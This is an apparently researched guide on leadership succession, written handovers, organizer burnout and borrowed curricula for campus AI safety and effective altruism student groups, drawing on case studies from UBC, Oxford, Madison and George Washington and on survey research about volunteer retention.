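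Participants taught by an expert may still take a long time to qualify as facilitators themselves. By Justice's standard, the next leader of UBC's upskilling program should have completed the exercises. After seven weeks of four-hour meetings, participants were only halfway through the curriculum's first chapter. A couple of them kept meeting over the summer, and Justice expected them to be halfway through the second chapter by September.

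## The case for early succession planning and written handovers

Groups that rely on alumni or experts still need someone to find them, assign them to cohorts and tell them what went wrong last year, and that person will also graduate. Some organizers think groups decline mainly because leaders start looking for successors too late and then pass on too little of what they know. They distinguish succession (finding and choosing the next leaders) from handover (passing on duties, access and know-how once those people have accepted).

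### The CEA study

The most detailed version of this argument is Antonio's *What university groups may be doing wrong in leadership succession*. CEA's university groups team had noticed that many effective altruism groups grew for a while and then lost momentum or went inactive, often around a change of leader. Antonio, a contractor for the team, spent two months interviewing organizers and collecting opinions from the team and from mentors in CEA's support program.

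Antonio calls the findings best guesses and has moderate confidence in them. The study doesn't give the number of organizers who took part or compare groups that planned early with groups that didn't. It also can't rule out that the decline came first. A group that is losing members has fewer people to choose from, so a bad succession may result from decline as well as cause it.

Antonio describes four ways leadership changes fail. In the simplest, leaders don't realize how long the process takes. They assume that a keen member will take over, or they don't meet members one-on-one often enough to know who might. Other leaders know that succession can be slow, but think their own group is safe because they have someone in mind. That person may be considering other options, or may never have heard a good argument for running a student group.

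Some groups choose a good successor and then rush the handover. The new leader starts without the group's documents, spends money badly, doesn't know which university staff to talk to, or arrives at the autumn club fair with no clear idea of what the group is for. A leader who follows general advice can also miss a local problem. For example, if many students at a university go abroad in the spring of their third year, the group loses them just when they are ready to lead, so it has to look for successors earlier.

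Antonio's main advice is to start looking for a successor 1 to 1.5 years before leaving. The leader would then hand over parts of the job during their last year and act only as an adviser in their last term. At Yale's effective altruism group, the main organizer traditionally became an adviser for their whole last year, and the Yale organizer who wrote about succession thought this had helped the group do more.

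This is a lot to ask of students, who have so little time. Under Antonio's rule, a student who takes the autumn fellowship in their third year would have to start looking for a successor as soon as it ended, and could run the group for at most two terms, or one under Yale's practice. A second-year could run it for up to four terms under Antonio's rule and three under Yale's, while a student on a one-year master's couldn't follow either. Groups that want long handovers therefore have to find leaders among first- and second-years or PhD students.

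### UBC, Oxford and George Washington

Antonio studied effective altruism groups, but AI safety organizers describe similar trouble. In a 2024 guide, organizers of 13 AI safety groups list succession planning as a significant challenge and rate that claim "confident", the middle of three levels. AI safety groups lose potential successors to research and policy jobs, whereas Antonio reports that effective altruism groups lose promising people to AI safety groups and to direct work on the problems those people care about.

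UBC's founders knew from the start that they would graduate within the year, but Lucy and Josh still found succession hard. They had less than the 12 to 18 months that Antonio recommends, though they did hand the group over to people they consider capable. They advise having every team member write thorough documentation for their role before the school year ends. They also suggest celebrating the change of leaders, because they regret not holding an end-of-year social for the team.

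The group's organizers did recruit early, though they didn't think of it as succession. More than 50 people came to the launch event, three offered to volunteer, and two of those three were core team members by the end of the year. Lucy and Josh think the event attracted competent people by letting them see a competent team at work.

One leader of Oxford's AI safety group ran it for a stressful year largely because it felt as though nobody else would. The group had set out to attract technical students interested in research, and when it needed new leaders, it had many clever members who found research more interesting and prestigious than organizing, but few who were good at organizing. Starting to plan earlier might not have solved this shortage. The leader thinks all this was predictable, and wishes the group had started planning a year before they took over and had looked from the first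 day for people who enjoy organizing. The handover to their own successor went very well, but they call that lucky.

A leader who starts looking for a successor 18 months ahead still won't find one if the group has admitted only people who want to do research. Georgia Tech's call for organizers each semester should reduce this risk.

*Reflections on building an AI policy student group* (Robins, 2026) describes the newest case, the AI Policy Accelerator at George Washington University. The founder started the group in January 2026, during their last semester, and recruited about five other organizers. Three of the main organizers, including the founder, were leaving at the end of that semester. The founder chose one of the most committed remaining organizers as the next head and planned to work with her over the summer so that she would be ready when classes began in August.

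Robins's reason for the summer work was that announcing the group and recruiting a team had taken a month of a semester little more than three months long. The group also has an advantage that UBC's lacked, because it belongs to the campus chapter of the Alexander Hamilton Society, a national foreign policy organization for students. The chapter's official club status, social media accounts and contacts remain when the AI group's leader leaves. Robins put in around 15 hours a week and thinks that time probably won't have been worth it if the group folds soon after the handover. When Robins wrote, the new head had not yet run a term.

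### Systems without a leader

Leaders can also start succession planning early but aim for the wrong thing. In *10 mistakes I made during our uni group succession*, Türker describes founding a vegan club at university and making succession a top priority. Türker planned to leave behind good systems and a team of volunteers who each knew part of the work and could run the club together. About ten motivated people took on responsibilities, but none turned out to be a good fit to lead. Türker now thinks a group without a leader becomes disorganized because nobody feels entitled to start anything.

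Türker then relied entirely on one responsible volunteer to take over, though she was losing interest, and never told her. Türker meant this kindly, to avoid scaring her off, but spent a long time training someone for a job she didn't want. She eventually left, and a friend of a friend who had never been involved in the club took over. The club survived, and Türker's later handover of an effective altruism group went much more smoothly.

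This is one founder's account of two clubs, neither of them about AI safety, but it is a useful warning against relying on good documents alone to keep a group going. It also suggests telling candidates plainly that they might lead, and asking what they think of that, before spending months on them.

### A calendar for a leader who graduates in June

Suppose a leader will graduate in June 2028 from a university with two terms a year. By Antonio's rule, they should start looking for a successor between December 2026 and June 2027. The calendar below starts in January 2027.

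| When | What the current leader does | What the successor does |
|---|---|---|
| January to May 2027 | Meets possible candidates individually and gives several of them small jobs | Is one of several people trying out the work |
| June to August 2027 | Agrees on a successor with the team and writes a transition plan | Helps prepare the autumn fellowship |
| September to December 2027 | Hands over one program at a time and meets the successor weekly | Runs more of the group each month |
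| January to May 2028 | Advises | Runs the group, including the spring fellowship |
| After June 2028 | Joins occasional check-ins | Leads alone and looks for the next successor |

January is a good time to meet candidates because the autumn fellowship has just ended and its facilitators remember who was reliable. Antonio suggests also meeting people who are curious but not yet very involved. The Yale organizer warns against simply choosing whoever is most excited, since that person may be bad at managing a group. The leader can soon learn who follows through by giving candidates small jobs, such as organizing a speaker event or recruiting facilitators for the spring cohorts.

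Third Bit's *Succession Planning*, a guide for people handing over projects, advises leaders not to pick a successor alone, because they aren't objective and the project may now need different strengths than when they took over. It suggests that the leader draft the transition plan and then finish it with the successor. Summer is a quiet time to do this, and the successor can also help then with work that most members never see, such as writing the application form and booking rooms.

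The leader could hand over the fellowship in stages during the autumn. In September, the leader and successor both read the applications and separately sort participants into cohorts, then compare their lists and discuss the differences. In October, the successor runs the facilitators' weekly meeting while the leader listens. By November, the leader comes only when asked, and they start on the next program together. Antonio recommends a fixed weekly meeting throughout to do the work together. Organizers often neglect this shared time in favor of logistics, or spend it redesigning the committee, but Antonio thinks it may matter most for keeping the successor motivated.

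Third Bit recommends giving people access to each system shortly before they need it, and making sure at least two people have each critical password. It also suggests that the leader take a week's holiday and leave the successor in charge. A campus group could do this in an ordinary week in November. The successor will find out what they don't know while the leader can still explain it.

The advisory term is easy to get wrong. In the vegan club, Türker, the founder, kept calling meetings and delegating tasks after finding a successor. Other members treated Türker's proposals as decisions and waited for Türker to fix things that went wrong. The new leader started offering more ideas only when Türker stopped talking.

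To avoid the problem, Third Bit recommends that leaders leave completely, because people are used to looking to them for answers. That seems too strict for a student group, where the new leader may be 19 and have nobody else to ask. The old leader can instead advise the successor privately, even from off campus, and stay out of organizers' meetings. For example, the *Current members* page of OAISI, Oxford's AI safety group, listed as an adviser a co-founder who was on leave from their degree to work for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the course of AI.

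The Yale organizer recommends regular check-ins after the old leader has left. One in August would make sense, before the successor runs autumn recruitment alone for the first time.

How soon the group has to repeat this process depends on the new leader's year of study. A second-year who took the fellowship in autumn 2026 would lead from January 2028, become an adviser in January 2029 and graduate that June. They would lead for two terms and have to start looking for a successor in the first. A first-year from the same fellowship would lead for four terms.

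Choosing a successor early also gives that person more time to change their mind. If Kairos is right that its best organizers now reach useful work in five to nine months, someone chosen in June 2027 could have a job offer by January. One of Third Bit's exercises describes a successor who takes a job two weeks before the leader's planned departure, after the other candidates have made different plans. A leader can prepare for this by giving a second candidate responsibility for a whole program. The second candidate is still useful if the successor stays. Both people who took over groups from Türker were more comfortable accepting because they would have a team they trusted.

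### What belongs in the handover file

Georgia Tech organizers Yixiong and Parv give the most developed advice on documentation. They tell groups to write how-to guides for recurring tasks, keep contact directories, and publish posts about what is harder to reduce to instructions. They argue that this time is well spent because a group will probably do more good after its current leaders leave than while they are there.

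In one post, the Georgia Tech AI Safety Initiative reported that eight people had joined its new self-study groups since late March 2025 and that it was too early to judge the results. A year later, it explained in another post that it had ended the groups because a demanding curriculum needs more contact than they provided. A future leader who reads both posts won't have to repeat the experiment to learn this.

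*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* (2025) identifies a few signs of poor planning, including leaders who keep important information to themselves and interested students who can't find out how to apply for leadership. It recommends that every leader write a transition document covering their role, account passwords, and what has worked and failed.

Most of this advice is about running a group. A person who takes over the fellowship also needs to know how to teach it and who can help. A handover file for facilitation should hold at least the following:

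- **Session plans, with notes on what failed.** The notes should say which reading nobody finished and which question got no answers. After the 2022 course at Harvard and MIT, for example, a note could have told the next organizer to move interpretability forward.
- **Participant feedback, with the original questions.** UBC asked participants at the start and end of the autumn course whether they intended to work on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Josh forgot to ask in the spring, so the founders couldn't compare the two terms. A reminder in the plans for the first and last sessions might have prevented this.
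- **Facilitators' contact details.** These should include what each person has led, when they graduate, and whether they would lead again or stand in for someone.
- **Procedures for rooms and mailing lists.** The next organizer needs to know who takes bookings, how early to ask, and who sends each department's newsletter. Georgia Tech's group now advises settling speakers and logistics around six weeks ahead and emailing speakers two to three months ahead.
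- **Access to accounts.** The file should say who controls the application forms, email, messaging workspace and shared folders. Penn's restarted group had lost access to several of these.
- **Reasons for major decisions.** Georgia Tech's organizers are thinking of moving the readings back into the sessions, for example. Whoever makes that choice would benefit from knowing why the group moved them out.

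Student unions already ask clubs for written handovers. Students' Union UCL, at University College London, told outgoing committees to finish theirs before June 12, 2026, the day before the new committees took office. Its handover template has sections for the club's finance code, passwords, equipment, contacts, deadlines and the duties of each role. The union also asks for a short report on the year's successes and what needs to improve.

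The University of Rochester's *Leadership Transitions* tells outgoing officers to forward their room reservations, list unfinished work, and meet with their successors to plan the first few months. It suggests questions for that meeting, such as what the new officer is most nervous about. *Committee Handovers*, from the University of York's students' union (YUSU), recommends talking through the handover document in person.

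These checklists cover money, dates and equipment better than most AI safety advice does. But unions write them for every kind of club, and they cover teaching only incidentally. UCL's template lists details of coaches and instructors among the things to pass on, with team tactics as an optional addition, but none of the three includes lesson plans or feedback from people who took a course.

UCL's timetable is also much shorter than Antonio's. Its committees don't start preparing their handovers until after the elections, so a new president may have only weeks to learn the job from the old one.

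The unions can help most with accounts and storage. UCL gives each club an official email account and decides every year who can use it, so a club can't lose the account when a president graduates. Both UCL and York want outgoing committees to write a handover document even if nobody has come forward to replace them, in which case UCL's union takes the document. An unregistered group like UBC's may have nobody outside the group to keep one.

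### Files that nobody reads

Critics of handover documents can point to many projects where students didn't write them properly. *Aalto-1, multi-payload CubeSat* (2021) describes a small satellite that students helped build over several years. The project's main challenge was keeping knowledge in the team. Documentation was often incomplete, even though students needed it to get credit for their work. Doctoral students, who formed the backbone of the project, helped it accumulate knowledge.

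Student teams that build rovers for an annual European competition have similar trouble. *Toward AI-Augmented Cooperative Engineering Workflows* (Sadik, Joublin et al., 2026) surveyed 14 of them. Thirteen used documents to hand over their work, 11 used coaching or mentoring, and nine held hands-on sessions, but none of the 14 called knowledge transfer easy. Designs changed faster than the documents, and the reasons behind important choices were often missing, so newcomers had to reverse-engineer what the previous team had built.

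The survey doesn't show that the documents were useless, since only one team had none and all the teams might have done worse without any. A rover is also far more complicated than an eight-week reading course. But missing reasons are a problem for a fellowship too. A session plan lists the paper for week four, but the next facilitator can't tell whether the group chose it carefully or in a hurry.

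Knowledge shared only in conversation can be lost when people leave. *Learning From Software Failures* (2025) reports interviews with ten people at a national space research center. Six said that frequent arrivals and departures caused the center to lose knowledge about past failures. One had joined shortly before a senior colleague left and was then alone with no experience. Another said that colleagues' written notes had saved a lot of time, especially when people were joining or leaving.

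People seem more willing to write documents that others visibly use. *Project-based Learning within a Large-Scale Interdisciplinary Research Effort* (2014) describes a research project in which students shared technical information on an internal wiki. The organizers found that documentation needed constant attention, but that most students accepted the work once they saw peers and mentors using what they had written.

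A fellowship can easily copy this. If facilitators open the session plan every week and add two lines to it after the discussion, they will notice a missing link or an unclear instruction in October, while the plan's author is still around. A leader who writes the whole file in May has to reconstruct the year from memory during exams and won't see anyone try to use it. The successor can also lead one autumn session using only the file and note every question they had to ask.

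Some evidence suggests that keeping people for longer also helps. Backston, Chemali and colleagues (2026), in *Student Volunteer Retention and Operational Stability in U.S. Student-Run Free Clinics*, surveyed attendees at a conference for student-run medical clinics. Respondents rated how likely volunteers at their clinic were to stay for at least a year. With each step up that scale, the odds of more frequent staffing difficulty were less than half as high, and the odds of more frequent disruptions were lower by a similar proportion. Neither the number of volunteers per shift nor having a strategy for maintaining staffing showed a clear association.

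Clinics are quite different from campus AI safety groups, and some of the 152 respondents in the analysis came from the same clinic. Well-run clinics may also simply keep their volunteers longer. Still, the result fits Antonio's advice to have the old and new leaders work together for months, which written documents can't replace.

### Inherited plans

A good handover can also make it too easy to repeat last year's plan. The Oxford leader kept the previous year's overall plan without examining it much, partly because following a plan was easier than making one, and partly because they assumed smarter people had already worked it out. They came to think this was a mistake, because organizers had tried few approaches to building AI safety groups and a different one might have worked much better. They also thought they would have been more motivated by a plan that felt like their own.

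The weekly talks, for example, took a lot of effort, and many of the most engaged members were happy to come to the socials without them. The leader was slow to cut back because the group had already invested so much in the series and because they had never decided what result would make them change course.

Oxford's founders changed their minds too. *Establishing Oxford's AI Safety Student Group* presented a model based on speaker events, socials, reading groups and supervised research projects. The founders later added a note saying that they no longer endorsed everything in the post and that their objectives had changed significantly, and they made the full document private. A group that had already copied the model would have had no reason to look for the update.

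Antonio recommends leaving room for the successor's ideas during the handover, because new leaders lose motivation when nobody listens to them. The outgoing and incoming leaders also need enough time together to agree on what the group is for. A successor who has only a checklist for running talks will probably keep running them, because it is hard to find something that works better without understanding what the talks are meant to achieve.

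The Oxford leader suggests asking organizers at other universities to criticize a plan, and choosing people who are comfortable doing so. The leader also suggests that the team imagine the year has ended badly and ask what went wrong, and that it decide in advance what attendance or feedback would lead it to drop a program. The outgoing leader could start by saying which parts of their own plan they would abandon. Robins did this at George Washington, where only five of the 12 people who signed up for a policy writing fellowship finished it. Robins recommends replacing the fellowship with a reading group, although it had taken more time than anything else the founder ran.

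A more pessimistic view is that these measures only delay the decline. One longtime organizer of discussion meetups has noticed that the first successor often does well because they learned directly from the founder. When that person leaves, there is no obvious replacement, somebody takes over reluctantly, and the group becomes a worse version of what it was. Newcomers who might have started something better see the existing group, find it dull and leave. The organizer wonders whether second-generation leaders should sometimes close a group instead of searching desperately for someone to continue it.

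*The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* takes the opposite position. Capable new students arrive every year, and finding a successor is much easier than reviving a dead group. Penn's experience supports this, though a proper handover would have made the restart easier. If the only candidate is reluctant, the leader could close the group and leave the file and the accounts with the student union. Anyone restarting it could then use as much of the old plan as they liked.

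## The case for a lighter workload: burnout and organizers' own careers

People who take over a group reluctantly have often seen how much work it is. Some organizers conclude that groups should do less. They think leaders leave because the job is too big to combine with a degree or keeps them from better work. On this view, even a well-prepared successor will soon leave for the same reasons.

### What researchers mean by burnout

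*Detecting Burnout Among Undergraduate Computing Students with Supervised Machine Learning* follows Maslach's model of burnout at work, in which burnout consists of exhaustion, a cynical or detached attitude, and a sense of achieving little. A burned-out student is worn out by studying, no longer cares about it, and feels incompetent at it. An organizer who sleeps badly before the club fair but still likes the work and thinks it is going well is stressed but not burned out.

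Exhaustion is much more common than full burnout. In *Behaviour and burnout in medical students*, 54.8% of 356 UK medical students were highly exhausted, but only 26.7% met the criteria for burnout. The 134 activists in *Burnout among disability activists in England* were also significantly more exhausted than disengaged. Burnout rates vary widely between studies. *Burnout and its association with extracurricular activities among medical students* (Almalki, Almojali and colleagues, 2017) found high burnout in 67.1% of 249 students in Saudi Arabia. Some students may therefore be burned out by their degrees before they start organizing.

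Research on activism often uses a different definition. *Activist Burnout Among Climate Justice Activists in Austria* defines burnout as accumulated stress from activism that forces someone to cut back or stop, at least for a while. It cites an estimate that 50–60% of activists in social movements burn out. But this definition only counts people who have already cut back or stopped, so the estimate can't show whether exhausted people are more likely to leave.

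### An overstretched year at Oxford

The Oxford leader who took the job because nobody else seemed willing has described constantly feeling overstretched and incompetent. The group ran weekly talks, socials with free food, reading groups, and research projects on which students spent about five hours a week for eight weeks. The leader also wanted it to appeal to philosophers, social scientists, economists, engineers and theoretical computer scientists. They thought the group did many things passably but few well.

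They enjoyed hosting reading groups, co-working and research sprints, but found logistics, talks and general introductory socials stressful. They had planned the year around what an ideal organizer would do, without thinking enough about what they and their team were good at. They also underestimated how long things would take, even after tracking their time, and now suggest that people like them double or triple any reasonable estimate.

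Delegating interesting work was surprisingly easy, and members did excellent jobs on projects they cared about. But nobody was keen to put up posters, set up rooms, manage attendance lists or write to the university. The leader hesitated to give these unpleasant tasks to fellow students and often did them instead.

After about a month, the leader was no longer especially excited about the group. They continued out of obligation, with constant low-level stress. They found this hard to tell the others, because it felt like a personal failure and they didn't want to let anyone down. The leader doesn't call this burnout, and they finished the year and handed the group over successfully. But because they hid the problem, the rest of the team had little reason to suggest cutting anything.

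Lucy and Josh, who founded UBC's group, describe their year more happily, but they also say the team tried to do too much too quickly after its successful launch event. Meetings produced more good ideas than the team could carry out, and even after ruthless cuts, the programs took more time and energy than expected. Besides its courses and policy reading group, UBC held five major events in two terms and tried fortnightly roundtable discussions, which drew six to nine people. The founders now generally recommend socials instead of roundtables, because participants' views varied so much that it was hard to maintain a shared understanding.

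### Two organizers who stopped

A clearer case of burnout comes from the effective altruism (EA) group at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Things EA group organisers need to hear*, Kenneth describes how he effectively became co-president after one semester as an organizer, while also becoming president of a new animal advocacy group and taking five classes. One key leader had graduated and others had taken time away for their mental health, so Kenneth had to work out most of the job alone.

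Attendance fell, and Kenneth sometimes sat in the office hoping somebody would drop by. Kenneth felt responsible for the failure and responded with more forms and events, partly to feel useful. Kenneth now thinks much of this was a waste of time, and that small jobs such as checking the inbox and getting the times right in the newsletter did more good.

Late in the spring semester, Kenneth was depressed, hopeless and "burnt out". Nobody measured this, but the exhaustion and sense of failure fit the researchers' definition much better than the Oxford leader's stress. Kenneth resigned from every position before the semester ended. A colleague became president of the animal advocacy group and someone Kenneth had been training took over the newsletter, with almost no harm to either group that semester. Kenneth's only regret about stepping back is not starting sooner.

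A friend of Kenneth's fared worse. He was due to become the EA group's vice president, also had duties in Madison's AI safety group, and was taking six classes. He once asked Kenneth to push him harder, and Kenneth told him to be more serious about contacting professors. Toward the end of that semester, the friend had to take time away from university. He has since returned to his studies but has little to do with effective altruism. Kenneth knows of at least two or three other student leaders who had substantial negative experiences because of the expectations and burdens placed on them.

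Both of these people had jobs running groups. A facilitator quitting partway through a course would do more immediate harm, because the cohort would lose its leader, but no campus AI safety group appears to have published an account of this happening.

### Does overwork make people leave?

Nobody appears to have surveyed the organizers or facilitators of campus AI safety groups about burnout. *Burnout & Compassion Fatigue Among Student Leaders in Helping Positions* (Sakamoto and Neapolitan, 2025) is a small case study of students in similar roles at Occidental College, so it can't be used to estimate the rate of burnout among student leaders in general.

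For *Retention in EA*, West (2021) spoke to about 20 people who knew about retention in effective altruism. They listed burnout and mental health among the main reasons people leave, along with life events such as moving or having a child, interpersonal conflict or a poor cultural fit, and being unable to contribute. Most of them organized groups outside universities, though, and they were reporting what they had seen when other people left.

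A larger survey, *Burnout and Belonging* (2023), covers 636 people who had registered for a summer program for young activists. On a 1-to-7 scale of agreement, respondents averaged 5.83 for feeling guilty about not doing enough and 4.71 for feeling tired from activism. College students reported somewhat more negative effects from activism than high school students, at 45.6 points against 41.1 on a scale that runs to 84. Respondents who reported more of these effects tended to have worse mental health, while those with a stronger sense of belonging to an activist community tended to have better mental health. But most respondents were of high school age, and because all of them had just signed up for more activism, the survey probably missed most people who had given it up.

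For *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?*, Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues (2026) talked to people who had given up activism. In 2022 they interviewed 35 unpaid volunteers from climate organizations in California, with an average age of 24, about what made it hard to stay involved.

| Obstacle mentioned | Still active (18 people) | No longer active (17 people) |
|---|---|---|
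| Burnout or overwork | 78% | 53% |
| School, work, family or other duties | 61% | 71% |
| Disagreement with the organization's strategy | 17% | 53% |
| Lack of community | 17% | 47% |
| Doubts about their own skills | 11% | 41% |

In these figures, the volunteers who stayed mentioned overwork more often than those who left, which doesn't fit well with the view that overwork drives people away. With so few people, the difference could easily be due to chance, and someone who stays longer has more time to burn out. But the people who left stood out much more for disagreeing with the strategy, lacking community and doubting their skills. A lighter workload wouldn't obviously have helped with any of these.

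The interviews give a better argument for spreading the work. One volunteer said that when people's commitment fluctuates, the most involved members take on more and burn out. Several former volunteers said leading was especially hard because they had to coordinate groups and handle logistics with little support. If a campus group has one overworked leader, that person also risks burning out, even if the other members have plenty of time.

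### The career argument

Organizers also leave because they could do more valuable work elsewhere, and *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* argues that many of them should put that work first. It starts from the possibility that AI will soon be able to do nearly all remote jobs, including AI safety research, which would leave human researchers only a few years to be useful. It therefore advises students who already do valuable research to protect their time and not give up full-time research to do more organizing. The post adds that the most impactful careers to come out of campus groups have often been the organizers' own, though it gives no figures.

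Students who don't yet do such research should ask whether they could within two or three years. If so, they can use the group to prepare, for example by running a reading group on papers they want to read anyway. One commenter regretted much of the time they had spent starting an AI safety club in college because it had taken time from building skills. They thought their direct work had since done much more good.

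The post still recommends keeping the group running, partly because the forecasts could be wrong and partly because students may become more distressed about AI, which could make emotional support the group's most important function.

The strength of this argument depends on the forecasts. The post, written in early 2025, cites AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave a 50% chance that such AI would arrive by the end of 2027. He assigned 38 of those 50 percentage points to 2025 and 2026, but it hadn't arrived by December 2026.

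The post also cites a longer forecast by the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, whose median estimate in November 2023 was 13 years until AI could do 99% of remote jobs, or late 2036. By January 2025, though, Cotra thought AI was improving almost twice as fast as expected on tasks that take human experts several hours. Even Kokotajlo's figures included a 24% chance that such AI would arrive after 2035 or never.

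How much research time a student loses by organizing depends heavily on which of these dates is right. Suppose someone could start useful research in January 2027 but organizes full-time for a year instead. They lose half of their research time if human research stops being useful at the end of 2028, and a tenth if it stops at the end of 2036. Few students organize full-time, so the loss is usually smaller, and it is smaller still for a student who isn't ready to do research.

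Short timelines also reduce the value of organizing, since new members need time to become useful. A University of Chicago organizer, commenting on Yixiong and Parv's account, thought that a student with no research experience would probably need three or more years to reach an organization that does good research, and that a first project with the group might save about a year. The commenter considered short timelines much less likely than most organizers do. They also argued that the students who take short timelines most seriously tend to drop out, so it makes sense for those who stay to plan for timelines of at least five years.

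Some groups' alumni have moved faster. In *Jessica McCurdy's Shortform*, McCurdy describes former members of one group who graduated within the past five years and now work in American AI policy, hold political office or have founded organizations. Many started in very impactful roles in less than two years. As an organizer, McCurdy often worried whether the work was having an impact, and still hears others worry that it won't produce results quickly enough. These are one group's successes, though, and some of those people might have done just as well without it.

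UBC's results were more modest. The founders know of about seven former participants who now work in AI safety, but the autumn fellowship had little effect on how many participants intended to enter the field. Lucy and Josh concluded that organizing doesn't reliably change students' career plans. But leading a group gives a student a good reason to contact professionals, and it was how the founders themselves entered the field.

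### How UBC managed without a founder

Program leads took over Lucy's work during the Pivotal Fellowship, so Lucy didn't have to choose between the group and a career. The fellowship also gave the group new connections to the wider field. To save volunteers' time, the group stopped inviting the whole team to every weekly leadership meeting and asked only the people who needed to be there, which also made the meetings more productive.

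UBC was in a good position to do this because Josh was still there, the spring fellowship needed only two cohorts instead of four, and the team was growing. By the end of the year, 12 organizers were running programs for a little over 50 participants, or about one organizer for every four participants. A group with two or three organizers would have struggled to cover for a founder without cancelling something.

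### Doing less, and sharing the rest

Organizers mostly agree that groups should run fewer programs, but apparently find it harder to agree on what to drop. The 13 groups behind *AI safety university organizing* were very confident that running a few programs well is better than running more with less support. But they were equally confident that groups should hold socials every week or two and that most large groups do too little outreach to faculty.

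The Oxford leader would cut talks first. They think two or three would have been enough, with more socials in place of the rest. They would keep more than one because students are busy in the first term and often miss events in its opening weeks. The Californian interviews also suggest that cutting the events where people make friends would be a risky way to save time.

A group can also stop doing work that other organizations do better. The organizers from the 13 groups generally agreed that groups should send members to outside research programs such as SPAR and MATS and concentrate on what has to happen locally. Another option is to offer newcomers something shorter than a full fellowship. In a poll at an organizers' workshop, five people favored this and two opposed it. By CEA's estimates, a four-week course would take each facilitator 10 to 16 hours, half the time of an eight-week one.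 Facilitators would spend fewer of those hours on people who were about to drop out, but the remaining participants would cover less material.

The Oxford leader recommends tracking how much energy each activity seems to take, as well as how many hours. A reading group and a talk might both take five hours, but a leader who enjoys reading groups and dreads hosting speakers will gain much more from cancelling the talk.

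Each remaining program should have an owner. The Oxford leader thinks the group's biggest successes came from people who each ran one thing they loved. The leader wishes they had chosen either clearly defined roles or small teams with full control of their own areas. Instead, responsibilities were vague, check-ins were occasional, and people forgot things. In Castiglione and colleagues' interviews, 22 of the 35 volunteers gave clear roles and ownership as a reason for staying involved. The proportion was about the same among those who later left, so clear roles probably aren't enough to keep people.

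Dull tasks need a different system because nobody wants to own them. If six organizers share five jobs (posters, room setup, attendance lists, food and receipts) and switch every two weeks, each person does every job once in a 12-week term and has two weeks off. A simple shared task board is enough to show whose turn it is. It is better for one person to handle correspondence with the university for the whole term, since the staff who book rooms will get tired of explaining the rules to someone new every two weeks.

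Co-facilitators can lighten the load in a similar way. The UBC students who spent two to four hours a week preparing a policy session would have averaged one to two hours by alternating weeks. If both facilitators attended every session, the group would spend more time in total on each cohort, so co-facilitation works only if the group has people to spare. Its main advantage is that the cohort still has a facilitator when one is ill, goes to a job interview or quits.

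None of this helps if organizers don't admit they are struggling. The Oxford leader now thinks people should plan around their actual motivation and capacity, and tell the team about both. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* suggests setting aside meeting time for personal check-ins and advises leaders to take breaks that others can see. Before assigning work, a team could also ask everyone how many hours they have over the next two weeks. Students may be more willing to answer honestly if the leader answers first and sometimes says zero.

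But these conversations shouldn't only be about work. Kenneth regrets treating the friend who later left university as somebody with potential instead of asking how he was. A group that asks only about capacity could miss someone like the friend, who was already overloaded but wanted to do more.

### Fewer programs, fewer successors?

The main objection to shrinking a group is that fewer people practice running it. Members of a group with one small program may never organize an event or manage a budget before somebody asks them to take over. They may also lose interest. West's informants listed having responsibilities, or recognition for their work, among the reasons people keep getting value from effective altruism. In the Californian study, ten of the 18 active volunteers said that training or mentoring from other members helped them stay involved, compared with two of the 17 who had left,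 one of the largest differences between the two groups.

Kenneth believes the Madison group survived graduations, absences and a bad semester because enough other people could do the work. A group that cuts its team along with its programs loses that protection.

A group can answer much of this objection by running fewer programs and dividing the remaining work among more people. A fellowship with three cohorts, for example, could use three facilitators, three co-facilitators, somebody to handle applications, somebody to arrange rooms and food, and an overall lead. Most of these nine jobs teach something that a future leader needs to know. Adding a speaker series and a hackathon would create more jobs, but nobody would learn much from them if the same exhausted leader did everything.

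This works less well for the smallest groups. A group with one cohort and three organizers has only about five jobs, and everyone already has at least one. It can still ask a participant to order the food or lead half a session. It should probably not start a speaker series until someone other than the leader wants to run it.

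## The case for relying on outside curricula, training and mentors

A small group can also save work by not writing its own course. The broader argument for relying on outsiders is that a club's members all leave within about four years, so anything kept only within the club is easily lost. Organizations with paid staff can update readings, write training materials and stay in touch with former organizers. Each new leader can then go to them for readings, training and contacts, even if the previous leader left nothing behind.

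Using outside resources also stops groups from repeating each other's work. When CEA was planning a support program for AI safety groups, Covarrubias (2023) estimated in *Strategic Vision for AIS Group Support* that one person working 30% of full time could put together a basic library of advice for organizers in about two months. That is roughly 100 hours, less than the Christchurch organizer spent on a single course, and dozens of groups could use the library.

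### Borrowing a course

As of 2026, BlueDot Impact runs courses on AGI strategy, technical AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. A student group can copy and adapt the reading lists, exercises, sample answers and discussion documents without asking permission. It has to credit BlueDot, make clear who is running the course, and accept that BlueDot isn't liable for errors. Many of the readings belong to others, so a group may need the owner's permission to copy or translate them.

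According to *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses* (Landes, 2026), a group that uses BlueDot's syllabus can issue certificates for its own course "based on the BlueDot Impact curriculum", but it can't advertise it as a round of a BlueDot course. Its participants also don't get BlueDot's career support or a place in its Slack community.

Campus groups still need to adapt borrowed materials. Most of BlueDot Impact's part-time courses consist of five weekly two-hour discussions among about eight people. A group that meets for 90 minutes would need seven meetings to cover the same ten hours. It may also want to change the content, as the Christchurch organizer planned to.

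Groups with enough expertise can write their own course. MIT AI Alignment has an eight-week curriculum for spring 2026 covering machine learning basics, threat models, methods of controlling AI systems, and policy. Few other groups have the people to write such a course, let alone revise it every year.

At the other extreme, a group could stop teaching and send its members to BlueDot's free online courses. But BlueDot selects its participants, and taking a local version first doesn't guarantee a place. The group would also find it harder to choose future facilitators, because its organizers would no longer see members discuss the readings.

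### Learning to facilitate without a predecessor

BlueDot Impact's *Facilitator Training* teaches the theory and practical skills of leading a discussion. BlueDot lets groups use the exercises and session plans but won't run the training for them. A new facilitator with no experienced colleague can read the plans alone, but needs other people to practice with. Two or three new facilitators could work through the exercises together in the week before term and take turns leading.

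In August 2026, BlueDot Impact also published a guide in which one of its facilitators, Chris, describes habits developed over many sessions. Two days before each session, Chris reminds participants to prepare and asks which exercises they have chosen, so that they don't all choose the same one. Chris also writes out answers to the exercises beforehand, because having an answer to compare makes it easier to challenge someone constructively. If a participant talks for more than a minute or two, Chris raises a hand to signal that the participant has two more sentences or 30 seconds, whichever is shorter.

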